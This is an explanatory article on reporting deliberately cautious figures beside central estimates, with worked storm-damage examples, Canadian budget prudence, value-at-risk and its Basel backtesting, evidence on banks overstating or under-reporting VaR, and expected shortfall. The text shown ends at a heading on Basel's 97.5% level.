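# Reporting deliberately cautious figures beside central estimates: value-at-risk, engineering design values, reasonable worst cases and AI risk

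## What a deliberately cautious figure is

A deliberately cautious figure is a number that its publisher intentionally sets on the harmful side of a best guess and labels as cautious. Banks publish such figures for trading losses, structural engineers use them for the strength of timber and the weight of snow on a roof, and British emergency planners use them to prepare for a pandemic. In each case the publisher expects the outcome to be milder than the figure most of the time. A cautious figure looks the same as a forecast on paper, and much of the trouble with cautious figures starts when a reader mistakes one for the other. Anyone who puts numbers on the risks from AI has to decide whether to publish a best guess, a cautious figure or both.

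### The statistics, on one example

Suppose a company owns a few hundred buildings and wants to know what storm damage will cost it next year, in thousands of pounds. Nobody can know the amount in advance, but an analyst can offer a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range in which the cost might fall, such as under 50 or between 50 and 100. Suppose the analyst chooses a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. This is a common choice for amounts that cannot drop below zero and are occasionally very high. Two numbers specify the distribution. The median is 100, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.8, so a year that is one standard deviation worse than the median costs about 2.2 times as much.

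The median is the value that the cost is equally likely to exceed or fall below, so the cost exceeds 100 in half of all years. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible costs, weighted by probability. Over a very long run of years, the company would pay this amount per year on average. For a lognormal cost, the mean equals the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation. Here that gives 100 × e^0.32, or about 138. The mean is higher than the median because a few very expensive years raise the average, and no year can be cheap enough to offset them.

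A central estimate is a best guess at a quantity, usually its median or its mean. The gap between 100 and 138 is reason enough to say which. (The single most likely cost, at the peak of the curve, is lower than either, at about 53. A director who asks for "the best guess" could fairly receive any of the three.)

A quantile is the value that the cost stays below with a stated probability. The tail level is the probability for the quantile that a cautious figure reports. The median is the 50% quantile. The formula 100 × e^(0.8z) gives higher quantiles of this cost, where z is the matching point on the standard bell curve, which is 1.645 for a tail level of 95% and 2.326 for 99%.

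| Figure | Value (£ thousand) | Chance that the cost exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 50% |
| Mean | 138 | 34% |
| 95% quantile | 373 | 5% |
| 99% quantile | 643 | 1% |

Both 373 and 643 are cautious figures for the same cost, and the company cannot choose between them on statistical grounds alone. Value-at-risk is the same kind of figure for a bank's trading losses. It is the loss the bank should exceed with only a stated small probability over a stated period.

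### What goes wrong without a label

Suppose the analyst sends the finance director one line: "Storm damage next year: 373." The director takes 373 to be the expected cost, but it is 2.7 times as high. If the company has ten regions with the same distribution, the director adds ten such figures and budgets about 3,730 for damage whose expected total is about 1,380.

A more careful director may do worse. If this director mistakes 373 for the middle of the range and adds a margin for bad years, and the margin happens to equal the ratio of the 95% quantile to the median, the result is about 1,390. The company would exceed that cost roughly once in 2,000 years. The arithmetic is correct, but two people have each added a margin for caution without knowing about the other's.

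*Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2015) notes that people widely assume, as the director did, that a single-number forecast is a mean, often with little justification. The forecaster may have reported a median or some other quantile, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that forecasters need to be given in advance either a directive, such as "report the mean" or "report the 95% quantile", or the rule that will score the forecast.

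Cautious figures can also distort comparisons between risks. In *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article on American cancer regulation, Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, with A twice as dangerous as B. Assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on the figures restricts the wrong one. Using the same rule for every risk would reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose the company's flood damage has a median of 150 and a log standard deviation of only 0.3. Its mean is about 157, above the 138 for storms, but its 95% quantile is about 246, well below the 373 for storms. The quantiles therefore rank the two hazards in the opposite order from the means, even though both quantiles use the same tail level. The quantile ranking is useful to someone setting aside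 cash for a bad year but misleading to someone deciding which hazard costs more over time.

Nichols and Zeckhauser expect that policy makers will discount estimates once they learn that the estimates are inflated, and that each will guess how much to discount. A publisher who wants readers to take a danger seriously then has an incentive to inflate further, and readers can learn little from the number about whether the danger is large or small.

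A director who sees 373 labelled "95% quantile" knows not to budget it as the expected cost, but can't work out from that figure alone what to budget instead. The storm cost has a median of 100. A second cost with the same 95% quantile but a log standard deviation of 0.2 has a median of about 268, so a sensible budget for it would be much larger.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Food Safety Authority, uses two terms for this, taken from earlier international work on chemical safety. "Coverage" is the probability that the real value is less harmful than the figure. "Degree of uncertainty" is how much less harmful it might be. The two costs have equal coverage but very different degrees of uncertainty. Decision-makers need the coverage to judge whether a figure is cautious enough,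 and the degree of uncertainty to judge whether it is too cautious or whether further study might lower it a lot. Benford and colleagues measure the degree of uncertainty by the width of an interval. A central estimate printed beside the cautious figure is a cruder measure, but most readers can use it at once. The director can take a budget and a reserve directly from "mean 138, 95% quantile 373".

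### Silent shading, safety margins and worst cases

Several other practices resemble reporting a figure labelled as cautious, and people often call them all "conservative". In one, a forecaster shifts an estimate towards safety but presents it as a best guess.

Canada's federal budgets of the late 1990s and early 2000s contained both labelled and unlabelled caution. Mike Joyce recounts in a study for the Institute for Research on Public Policy that the government introduced explicit prudence factors in its 1995 budget, including a contingency reserve. Any reader could see the reserve and subtract it. Surpluses were still repeatedly larger than announced, and in 2004 the finance minister commissioned the economist Tim O'Neill to find out why. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute, drew attention to O'Neill's finding of "implicit prudence", an unacknowledged buffer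 on top of the declared ones. In his letter to the minister, which appears in Department of Finance Canada's *Minister of Finance Tables Study on Government's Economic and Fiscal Forecasting* (2005), O'Neill concluded that the government's promise never to run a deficit had contributed significantly to the unexpectedly large surpluses. The promise created an incentive to err towards surplus, because even a small deficit would break it.

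The Department of Finance Canada put the average gap at $5.6 billion a year from 1997–98 onwards. Some of that was presumably declared reserve that the government never needed, and some was error. Outsiders could not tell how much was undeclared caution, which is the main objection to the practice. Joyce judges that the budgeting framework repaired the public finances but ended up undermining credibility.

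Forecasters can also shade a figure towards optimism without saying so. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) compares the single numbers that forecasters gave for American growth and inflation with the full probability distributions they gave for the same quantities. Most of the single numbers were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution, but those that weren't tended to be more optimistic about the economy.

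With a long enough record, an outsider can sometimes work out how far a forecaster's figures are biased. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of forecasts for 42 American locations with the weather that followed, and found the probabilities biased towards rain, most of all from April to September. Such a comparison can reveal a bias but not whether anyone intended it. Schmidt and colleagues estimate which quantile, or similar summary, a series of forecasts represents. They applied the method to the US Federal Reserve's growth forecasts and to European rainfall forecasts for London, and found that both tended to exaggerate when something extreme seemed to be coming. These methods are laborious and need many forecasts with known outcomes. No such record exists for a danger that has seldom or never materialised,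 so only the publisher can tell readers how far the figure is biased.

A safety margin added at the decision does not change the estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a homeowner who pays $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire. The expected loss is $100, so the homeowner pays an extra $100 for safety without exaggerating the chance of fire. They think caution belongs in the decision, so assessors should report the range of estimates with the probability of each, and policy makers should then work from the expected value. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, policy makers should use the expected risk of about 2 in 100,000.

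This is a strong argument against a cautious figure that stands alone or passes for an estimate. It is weaker against one reported beside the mean, because readers can still use the mean. Some decisions also need the high figure. The homeowner can choose sensibly because they know both the expected loss and the size of the bad outcome, but a company told only "138" would not know how much cash to hold for a bad year. Benford and colleagues accept a single conservative estimate, provided that the decision-maker, not the assessor, has chosen the acceptable probability of something worse.

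The last kind of cautious figure is a worst case with no probability attached. For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams, and later nuclear power plants, to withstand the flood from the "probable maximum precipitation", officially defined as the greatest rainfall physically possible at a given place. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling case that rainfall has such an upper limit, and noted that real storms have exceeded past estimates. The cost in the storm-damage example is lognormal, so it has no maximum. Its 99.9% quantile is about 1,185, its 99.99% quantile is about 1,960, and higher quantiles keep increasing without limit. Anyone who gives a "worst case" for this cost is choosing a quantile without stating its probability.

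The undisclosed choice can vary widely. The committee roughly estimated that current estimates of maximum rainfall correspond to annual probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. It recommended redefining the figure as a rainfall with a stated, extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year. It also pointed out that somebody must then choose that probability. If it were 1 in 10,000 for each of the country's more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, about two would fail catastrophically each year, and the committee called the acceptable level a question for society. The UK government also tries to stop short of the absolute worst with its reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible form of a risk after planners set aside highly unlikely versions.

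### Which direction is cautious

So far caution has meant a higher number, because the company pays for storm damage. A roofing firm that earns its money from the repairs would worry about a quiet year instead, so its cautious figure from the same distribution is the 5% quantile, about 27. If it used the company's 373 and hired staff to match, it would have too little work nineteen years in twenty.

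Readers need to know what a figure is for before they can understand what "conservative" means. When engineers check a beam, the cautious value is low for its strength and high for the load on it. *What is a characteristic value for soils?* (Länsivaara, Phoon and Ching, 2021) describes the rule in EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design. Unless the code for a particular material states otherwise, engineers use the 5% quantile where a low value of a material property matters and the 95% quantile where a high value does. For stiffness they normally use the mean. Where a safety check is sensitive to variation in a property, the standard has them consider both an upper and a lower value. For loads, the paper gives the example of a load that engineers expect to be exceeded once in fifty years on average.

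### What a complete cautious figure includes

Benford and colleagues hold that calling an estimate conservative is not transparent unless the assessor specifies the target quantity and the probability. It also mixes assessing a risk with deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the assessor has then made that decision without saying so. Their requirements, together with the need for a central estimate, imply that the publisher of a cautious figure should state five things.

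1. **The quantity**, with its unit, period and scope. "Storm damage" might or might not include lost rent.
2. **The tail level.** "High" or "prudent" could mean 373 or 643.
3. **The assumptions** on which the figure is conditional. Assessors can rarely quantify every source of uncertainty, and a 95% quantile holds only if the things they took as fixed turn out as assumed.
4. **The central estimate** beside it, with a note of whether it is the mean or the median.
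5. **The decision** that the figure serves, which settles the cautious direction and warns off readers with some other use in mind.

The decision-maker should choose the quantity, the tail level and the decision, with an assessor's help if needed, and the assessor should do the calculation. If the decision-maker has not chosen a tail level, Benford and colleagues suggest that assessors give estimates at several levels and leave the choice open.

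A complete statement about the storm damage might read: "The company's repair costs from storms next calendar year have a mean of £138,000 and a 95% quantile of £373,000, assuming that it neither buys nor sells buildings and that storms are as frequent as in the past thirty years. The company will use the 95% quantile to set its cash reserve."

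## Value-at-risk: a stated quantile checked against outcomes

The company with the storm damage would need decades to check its 95% quantile, because it gets only one outcome a year. Banks calculate value-at-risk (VaR), a cautious figure for trading losses, every working day, so they can compare it with about 250 outcomes a year. Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have counted how often trading losses exceed VaR, and they can make a bank hold more capital if the count is too high.

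### Definition and a small example

A VaR figure is defined for a portfolio, a period and a tail level. If L is the loss over the period, with a profit counted as a negative loss, the VaR at tail level p is the smallest amount v for which the probability that L exceeds v is no more than 1 − p. A one-day 99% VaR of £1 million means that the bank expects to lose more than £1 million on about one trading day in a hundred. O’Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, define VaR from the profit side as F⁻¹(q), where F is the distribution of trading results and q is 1%. This is the same quantity with a minus sign, which banks usually drop when they publish it.

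Suppose a small desk had these results on twenty consecutive days, in thousands of pounds:

+12, −8, +30, +5, −22, +17, −3, +9, −41, +14, +2, −15, +26, +7, −11, +19, −6, +33, −27, +4

The three worst days lost 41, 27 and 22. Only one of the twenty days, or 5%, lost more than 27, so the 95% VaR is 27. Two lost more than 22, so the 90% VaR is 22. A 99% VaR is harder to estimate, because twenty days are far too few to show what a 1-in-100 day looks like. Ranking the days gives 41, which is only the worst loss in the sample. The alternative is to assume a distribution. The results have a standard deviation of 19.3, and if they follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 99% VaR is 2.326 × 19.3, or about 45. That figure depends more on the assumed curve than on the large losses the desk has observed.

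Large banks can't just rank their past results, because their positions change. Three of the five American banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used "historical simulation" instead. The bank takes the market movements of each past day, works out how they would have affected its current positions, and ranks those hypothetical results. The histories averaged about three years, and the calculation could involve several thousand prices and rates.

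The small desk's mean result was a profit of about 2, which is small compared with any of its VaR figures. Banks usually leave out this central estimate. The expected one-day gain or loss on a fixed portfolio is close to zero, so readers can assume zero without much error. The results that banks actually report have had a mean further from zero.

### From J.P. Morgan to the 1996 rule

Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, finds the idea in American regulation that predates the term. In 1980 the Securities and Exchange Commission based its capital rules for securities firms on the losses a firm might suffer, with 95% confidence, during a thirty-day liquidation. Firms then adapted the calculation for their own use.

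J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide system in the late 1980s. Each day its trading units e-mailed in the sensitivity of their positions to several hundred market factors, and staff combined these into figures that included a one-day 95% VaR. From 1990, the VaR and the day's profits and losses appeared in a report that was prepared for the 4:15 p.m. Treasury meeting and then sent to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. Clients saw the system at a research conference in 1993 and asked to buy it. Till Guldimann, one of its architects, proposed giving them what they needed to build their own, and the bank released the method as RiskMetrics in October 1994. *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) describes the package as a fifty-page technical document with free data on volatility and correlation for roughly twenty markets. Holton thinks that RiskMetrics contained little that was technically new and mattered because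 it brought VaR to a wide audience.

Regulators soon followed. In 1996 the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (now spelled Basel), which brings together central banks and supervisors from the major financial centres, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to determine how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Under the terms set out in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank must calculate VaR daily at the 99% level for a ten-day holding period, using at least a year of market history. Its capital charge is the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days.

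For the small desk, the one-day 99% VaR was about 45. The Committee let banks convert a one-day figure to ten days by multiplying by the square root of ten, which is right if daily results are independent and equally volatile. That gives a ten-day VaR of about 142. If the desk's VaR had stayed at that level for sixty days, it would need about 426 in capital, three times the ten-day VaR and more than ten times its worst daily loss.

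Many banks objected that the multiplier was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee replied that market movements have "fat tails", meaning that extreme days are more common than a bell curve implies. It added that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that models miss both intraday trading and exceptional events. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* also defends a single multiplier as practical, because banks don't have to model rare or as yet unobserved events and supervisors don't have to assess such modelling.

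The multiplier also separates estimating risk from adding a safety margin, roughly as Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted. The bank is supposed to estimate the 99% quantile accurately, without shading it up or down, and supervisors then add a margin that everyone can see. VaR is cautious because of its tail level, so a bank that reports twice the true 99% quantile has made an error, even though it erred on the safe side.

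### How the backtest works

Backtesting means counting how often outcomes exceed a published figure and comparing the count with the stated probability. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) sets out the procedure. At the close of each day, the bank calculates a one-day 99% VaR for its current positions, then compares it with the next day's profit or loss. A loss larger than the VaR is an exceedance, which the Committee calls an "exception". Every quarter the bank counts the exceedances over the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceedances over that period.

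The test uses one-day figures, although the capital charge uses ten-day ones, because a bank may change its positions a great deal in ten days. Even one day's result includes fees and intraday trades that VaR does not cover. The Committee therefore urged banks to test against both their actual results and the results they would have had if they had left the previous evening's positions unchanged.

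The count then determines the multiplier:

| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring a faulty VaR up to the 99% standard. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. On a bell curve, the 99% quantile is about 1.14 times the 98% quantile, so the multiplier of 3 needs to rise by about 0.40. The Committee noted that fat tails could require a larger increase.

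In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes that the multiplier should rise, and the bank has to show that its model is sound to avoid the increase. The bank might show that it was unlucky, or that one trading unit caused the trouble. In the red zone, the multiplier rises automatically in all but the most extraordinary circumstances, and the supervisor can forbid the use of the model if its problems are severe.

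### How often the backtest is wrong

If a model is accurate and exceedances are independent from day to day, the chance of exactly k exceedances in 250 days is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of none is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chance of four or fewer is 89.2%, so an accurate model has five or more exceedances in about 11% of years.

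The opposite error is larger. The same formula with a 2% daily chance describes a model that covers only 98% of days, and such a model has four or fewer exceedances 43.9% of the time. The Committee's binomial probabilities give these results for models of different quality:

| True coverage | Expected exceedances | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
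| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The backtest therefore catches very inaccurate models but often misses moderately inaccurate ones. Even a model that covers 98% of outcomes instead of 99% gives a VaR about 12% too low if returns follow a bell curve, and one that covers 97% gives a VaR about 19% too low. No cut-off avoids both rejecting accurate models and accepting inaccurate ones, so the Committee chose three zones over a single pass mark. It accepted that the test was "limited and imperfect" but preferred it to relying entirely on a supervisor's judgement.

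More data would make it easier to distinguish an accurate model from a 98% model. Over 1,000 trading days, the accurate model should average ten exceedances and the 98% model twenty. If the yellow zone began at fifteen, the accurate model would have about an 8% chance of reaching it, and the 98% model would have only about a 10% chance of staying below it, instead of 44%. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and by then the bank will have changed its positions and probably its model.

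The calculation also assumes that exceedances are independent. The next set of studies found that they cluster in practice, so an otherwise reasonable model can go years without any and then have ten in a few months.

### Too high in calm years, too low in crises

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses confidential daily figures from six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Across 3,640 bank-days, accurate 99% VaRs would have produced about 36 exceedances. The banks had 16, and 14 of those fell in the 385 bank-days between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The exceedance rate was therefore about 3.6% in those three months and 0.06% the rest of the time, so the 1% rate implied by a 99% VaR was wrong for both periods. At one bank, the losses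 that exceeded the VaR did so by an average of more than four standard deviations of its daily results.

Part of the excess caution came from an unpublished central estimate, the banks' average profit. The banks calculated VaR on their positions alone but compared it with results that included fees, and all six made money on average. One bank's mean daily profit was almost one standard deviation above zero. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average exceedance rate rose to about 1%, although the three most cautious banks hardly changed and the bunching of exceedances in 1998 got worse. According to O'Brien and Szerszen, rules that took effect in 2013 require banks to leave fee income out of the results they use for the test.

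Some banks also calculated a VaR for each group of positions, such as currencies and interest rates, and added them up as though large losses would occur in every group at once. The finance director who added ten regional storm figures made the same mistake. This is compounded caution, the excess that results when several cautious inputs go into one calculation. Several of the most cautious banks relied heavily on such sums, and regulations required any bank that built its total VaR from separate parts to simply add them.

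The backtest may have encouraged high figures. A supervisor can penalize a bank for five exceedances, but zero exceedances count as green. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, answers the question in the title with "very inaccurate!" and adds these one-sided penalties to the list of causes. A bank that inflates its VaR must hold more capital, but a bank with capital to spare may not mind much.

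Berkowitz and O'Brien then tried a much simpler method that ignored the banks' positions and forecast each bank's daily VaR from its past profits and losses. They used a statistical model (GARCH) that raises its estimate of volatility after large moves. The resulting VaRs were lower on average than the banks' own, and losses exceeded them on about 1% of days. Yet both the total and the largest losses beyond VaR were about the same as under the banks' models. The banks had more information but reacted too slowly, partly because regulators required them to use at least a year of market history.

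Canadian banks were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the six largest over 7,354 trading days and found two exceedances where they expected 74. They estimate that the banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%, and attribute this to extreme caution and a failure to allow for diversification when combining figures from different businesses. An accurate 99% model would almost never produce so few exceedances, but all six banks could comfortably pass the regulatory backtest.

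During the financial crisis the error reversed, and banks' VaRs became too low. O'Brien and Szerszen compared five large American banks before and after June 2007. In the earlier period most had almost no exceedances, and their average VaR was roughly twice what a 99% VaR should have been. During the crisis, three banks had exceedance rates between 2.7% and 4%, and the other two had rates of 5% and 10%. A 10% rate is about 25 exceedances a year. The banks' VaRs took months to reflect a jump in market volatility that had happened within weeks.

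Over the whole period, the exceedance rates of four of the five banks were not significantly different from 1%, so an outsider with only the long-run count would have passed them. Something similar may have happened in Canada. Chen and Zheng (2010), in *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, counted 47 exceedances at the five biggest banks over 4,340 days that included the crisis, against an expected 43. Given the two exceedances that Pérignon and colleagues found earlier, the banks' figures look inflated rather than accurate, and the crisis probably brought the count up to near the expected number.

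### Reporting less risk when capital is scarce

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, ask whether banks also deliberately under-report their VaR. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model would average about 0.63 exceedances a quarter. The overall average was 0.54, but again it differed greatly between periods. It was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Quarterly counts at the Swiss bank UBS ranged from 0 to 25.

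Reporting a low VaR reduces a bank's capital requirement immediately, while the penalty comes later and only if enough exceedances follow. This is most attractive to a bank that is short of capital and would find it expensive to raise more. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and controlled for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter. Extra risk-taking alone should not cause this, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher VaR, and losses should still exceed it one day in a hundred.

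A bad model could cause this if it went wrong just as capital ran low. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues looked at banks near the edge of the green zone. A bank with four or more exceedances in the past three quarters can expect to land in the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose from another. Banks with four to eight averaged 2.38 exceedances in the following quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. However, the group with four to eight contains only 24 observations, and a bank that has just had several exceedances is also more likely to have an outdated model. Low equity had a stronger effect in that group, which is stronger evidence, though it depends on the same 24 observations.

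Banks' reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility when their equity was low. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on the models by hand and found that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. A bank can do this without falsifying anything, because the rules let it choose how to simulate losses and how much historical data to use.

Some deliberate understatement therefore seems likely, but nobody can observe its size directly. Begley and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understates VaR by about 20%. If daily returns follow a bell curve, a VaR understated by that much covers about 97% of days, and a model with 97% coverage has only a 13% chance of staying in the backtest's green zone for a year. The backtest would probably catch the understatement, but the bank would have the use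 of the capital until then. The effect was also strongest when the whole banking system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed reliable figures.

### The charge of false assurance

Critics had warned of such failures well before 2007. Holton quotes the trader and author Nassim Taleb, who wrote in 1997 that VaR risked "lulling an innocent investor or business manager into a false sense of security". Taleb objected that VaR compresses a complicated position into one number, and that its inputs, unlike physical constants, are unstable. A manager who would be wary without a number might take on more risk when given a precise one.

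The economist Jon Danielsson published an early critique of VaR's limits in unstable markets in 2002. His later work with Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand warned that if many banks use VaR to limit their trading, a rise in volatility pushes all their VaRs up together. The banks may then sell at the same time, which would make the market more volatile and add to the losses VaR was supposed to measure.

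Holton doubts some of this. He suspects that some of the hostility came from traders who disliked independent oversight, and he argues that forced sales in currency or bond markets would be partly offset because other traders would be forced to buy. O'Brien and Szerszen also doubt that the selling spiral operated through VaR in 2007 and 2008. The banks' VaRs rose together, but over months, which seems too slow for the mechanism Danielsson and colleagues describe.

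The best defence of VaR is that it is informative even when its level is wrong. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor at the University of California, Irvine, found that American banks' published VaRs were significantly correlated with the size of their trading gains and losses in the following quarter. O'Brien and Szerszen cite that result and found the same for daily figures at most of their banks before the crisis and at three of the five during it. The other two had the most exceedances. Pérignon and Smith, whom they also cite, found no such link at five large banks in several countries, so VaR's predictive power evidently varies from bank to bank.

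This defence and Taleb's criticism are compatible. An analyst could often use VaR to see that a bank was taking more risk than last year, but someone who relied on its level to judge how much the bank might lose in a crisis would have been badly misled. Comparing one bank with another was harder because methods differed, and results could vary even when the method was the same. Holton describes an experiment in which Marshall and Siegel gave eleven software vendors the same portfolios, data and RiskMetrics method. The standard deviation of the vendors' answers was 1% of the median for currency forwards and 21% for interest rate swaps.

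Bank of America told investors in its 2008 annual report that losses would exceed its VaR two to three times a year on average. Readers could tell from this that VaR was not a worst case, but not how large those losses might be or that they might all come in one autumn.

### The value and limits of counting

Because the banks published a tail level, outsiders could check their figures against outcomes. Pérignon and colleagues extracted the daily figures from the banks' annual reports to estimate how far each bank was overstating its risk. Outsiders could not do this for Canada's federal budgets because the caution in them was undeclared. Counting how often losses exceed the published figure can reveal both overstated and understated risk, but supervisors chose to penalize only understatement.

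The penalty was small compared with the errors of 2007 and 2008. At the two worst banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study, the average VaR was at most 30% of the true 99% quantile, so it needed to more than triple. Moving from green to red raises the multiplier by only a third, from 3 to 4, and only after the exceedances have happened. The original multiplier of 3 helped more. If the ten-day figures were wrong by the same proportion, it would have brought capital at those banks to as much as 90% of the true quantile, but left none of the margin meant to cover losses beyond it.

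A count of exceedances also doesn't reflect their size. If the small desk's VaR is 45, a loss of 46 and a loss of 460 each add one to the count. The Basle Committee told supervisors to worry more about the larger loss, but the multipliers in its table don't depend on loss size. The Committee has since based this capital charge on expected shortfall, the average loss in the cases beyond a stated quantile. It kept the backtest, and the version of its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* effective from January 2022 covers how banks should carry it out.

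The 1996 test checked only the one-day VaR, but the capital charge used the ten-day figure. A year contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, so losses would exceed an accurate ten-day 99% VaR about once every four years on average. A supervisor who wanted even ten exceedances to judge it by would have to wait about forty years.

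## Expected shortfall: the average loss beyond the quantile

Suppose two trading desks each have a one-day 99% VaR of £45,000. On the one day in a hundred when losses exceed that, the first desk loses £50,000 on average and the second loses £500,000. The second desk might be selling insurance against market crashes, which brings in a small premium on most days and costs a great deal on a few.

Real banks have had losses far beyond their VaR. Berkowitz and O'Brien found losses at one American bank that exceeded VaR by four or more standard deviations. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses beyond an accurate 99% VaR exceed it by only about a third of a standard deviation on average.

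A capital rule based on VaR can also encourage such positions. A bank that sells protection against an event with a 0.8% chance collects the premium, and its 99% VaR may not change. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), which proposed replacing VaR in the capital rules, listed this incentive to take on tail risk among the weaknesses of the 1996 regime.

### Definition

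Expected shortfall (ES) at tail level p is the average loss in the worst 1 − p share of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, contrast the questions that the two measures answer. VaR gives the smallest loss in the worst 1% of cases, and ES gives the average loss in those same cases. In symbols,

ES_p = (1 / (1 − p)) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from p to 1,

so ES is the average of the VaRs at every tail level above p. At the 99% level, the two desks have ESs of £50,000 and £500,000.

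With a list of past results, ES is the average of the worst ones. The small desk in the previous section had twenty daily results, and on its two worst days it lost £41,000 and £27,000. Its 90% ES is therefore £34,000, compared with a 90% VaR of £22,000. For the storm damage, with its median of £100,000, the 95% quantile is £373,000 and the 95% ES is about £548,000. A company that holds £373,000 in reserve can expect to fall short one year in twenty, and in those years it will need about £175,000 more on average.

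### VaR can penalise diversification

Mathematicians had a second objection to VaR. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Larger losses should never give a lower figure. Doubling every position should double the figure, and adding a sum of cash should reduce it by that sum. VaR has these three properties but lacks the fourth, subadditivity, which requires the figure for a combined portfolio to be no higher than the sum of the figures for its parts.

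An example with two bonds shows the failure. Each bond has an independent 0.8% chance of default, in which case the holder loses 100. For one bond, the chance of any loss is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is 0. For the pair, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, which is above 1%, so the VaR rises to 100.

The ES of one bond is its average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The bond loses 100 in 0.8% of all cases and nothing in the other 0.2%, so its ES is 80. For the pair, both bonds default in 0.0064% of all cases, with a loss of 200, and the loss is 100 in the rest of the worst 1%, so the pair's ES is 100.64.

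| Holding | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 80 |
| Sum of the figures for two separate bonds | 0 | 160 |
| Both bonds together | 100 | 101 |
| Twice as much of a single bond | 0 | 160 |

A trader with 200 to invest and a limit on VaR would put it all into one bond and lose 200 if it defaulted, whereas a limit on ES would lead the trader to split the money between bonds.

Acerbi and Tasche point out that if each branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own VaR, the bank as a whole may still have too little. A sum of VaRs is not necessarily cautious. It was too high for the American banks, but for the two bonds it is 0, while the VaR of the pair is 100.

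ES always has the fourth property. On the combined portfolio's worst 1% of days, neither part can have lost more on average than it did on its own worst 1% of days, so the combined average can't exceed the sum of the parts' separate averages.

Expected shortfall needs a careful definition when many cases have the same loss. Acerbi and Tasche's definition averages exactly the worst 1% of cases, even when that means counting only some of the cases with the same loss. Averaging every loss at least as large as the VaR is simpler, but the objection to VaR then applies again. For one bond the VaR is 0, so this simpler method averages all possible outcomes and gives 0.8, while for the pair it gives about 100.

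They consider subadditivity so basic that they refuse to call VaR a risk measure, which seems too strong. If losses follow a bell curve, VaR never penalises diversification at these tail levels, and for many ordinary portfolios the problem may never arise. It is most likely with rare, large losses such as defaults. But banks did hold positions exposed to such losses, and the Basel Committee names credit-related products as a key source of losses in the financial crisis.

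### Why Basel chose 97.5%

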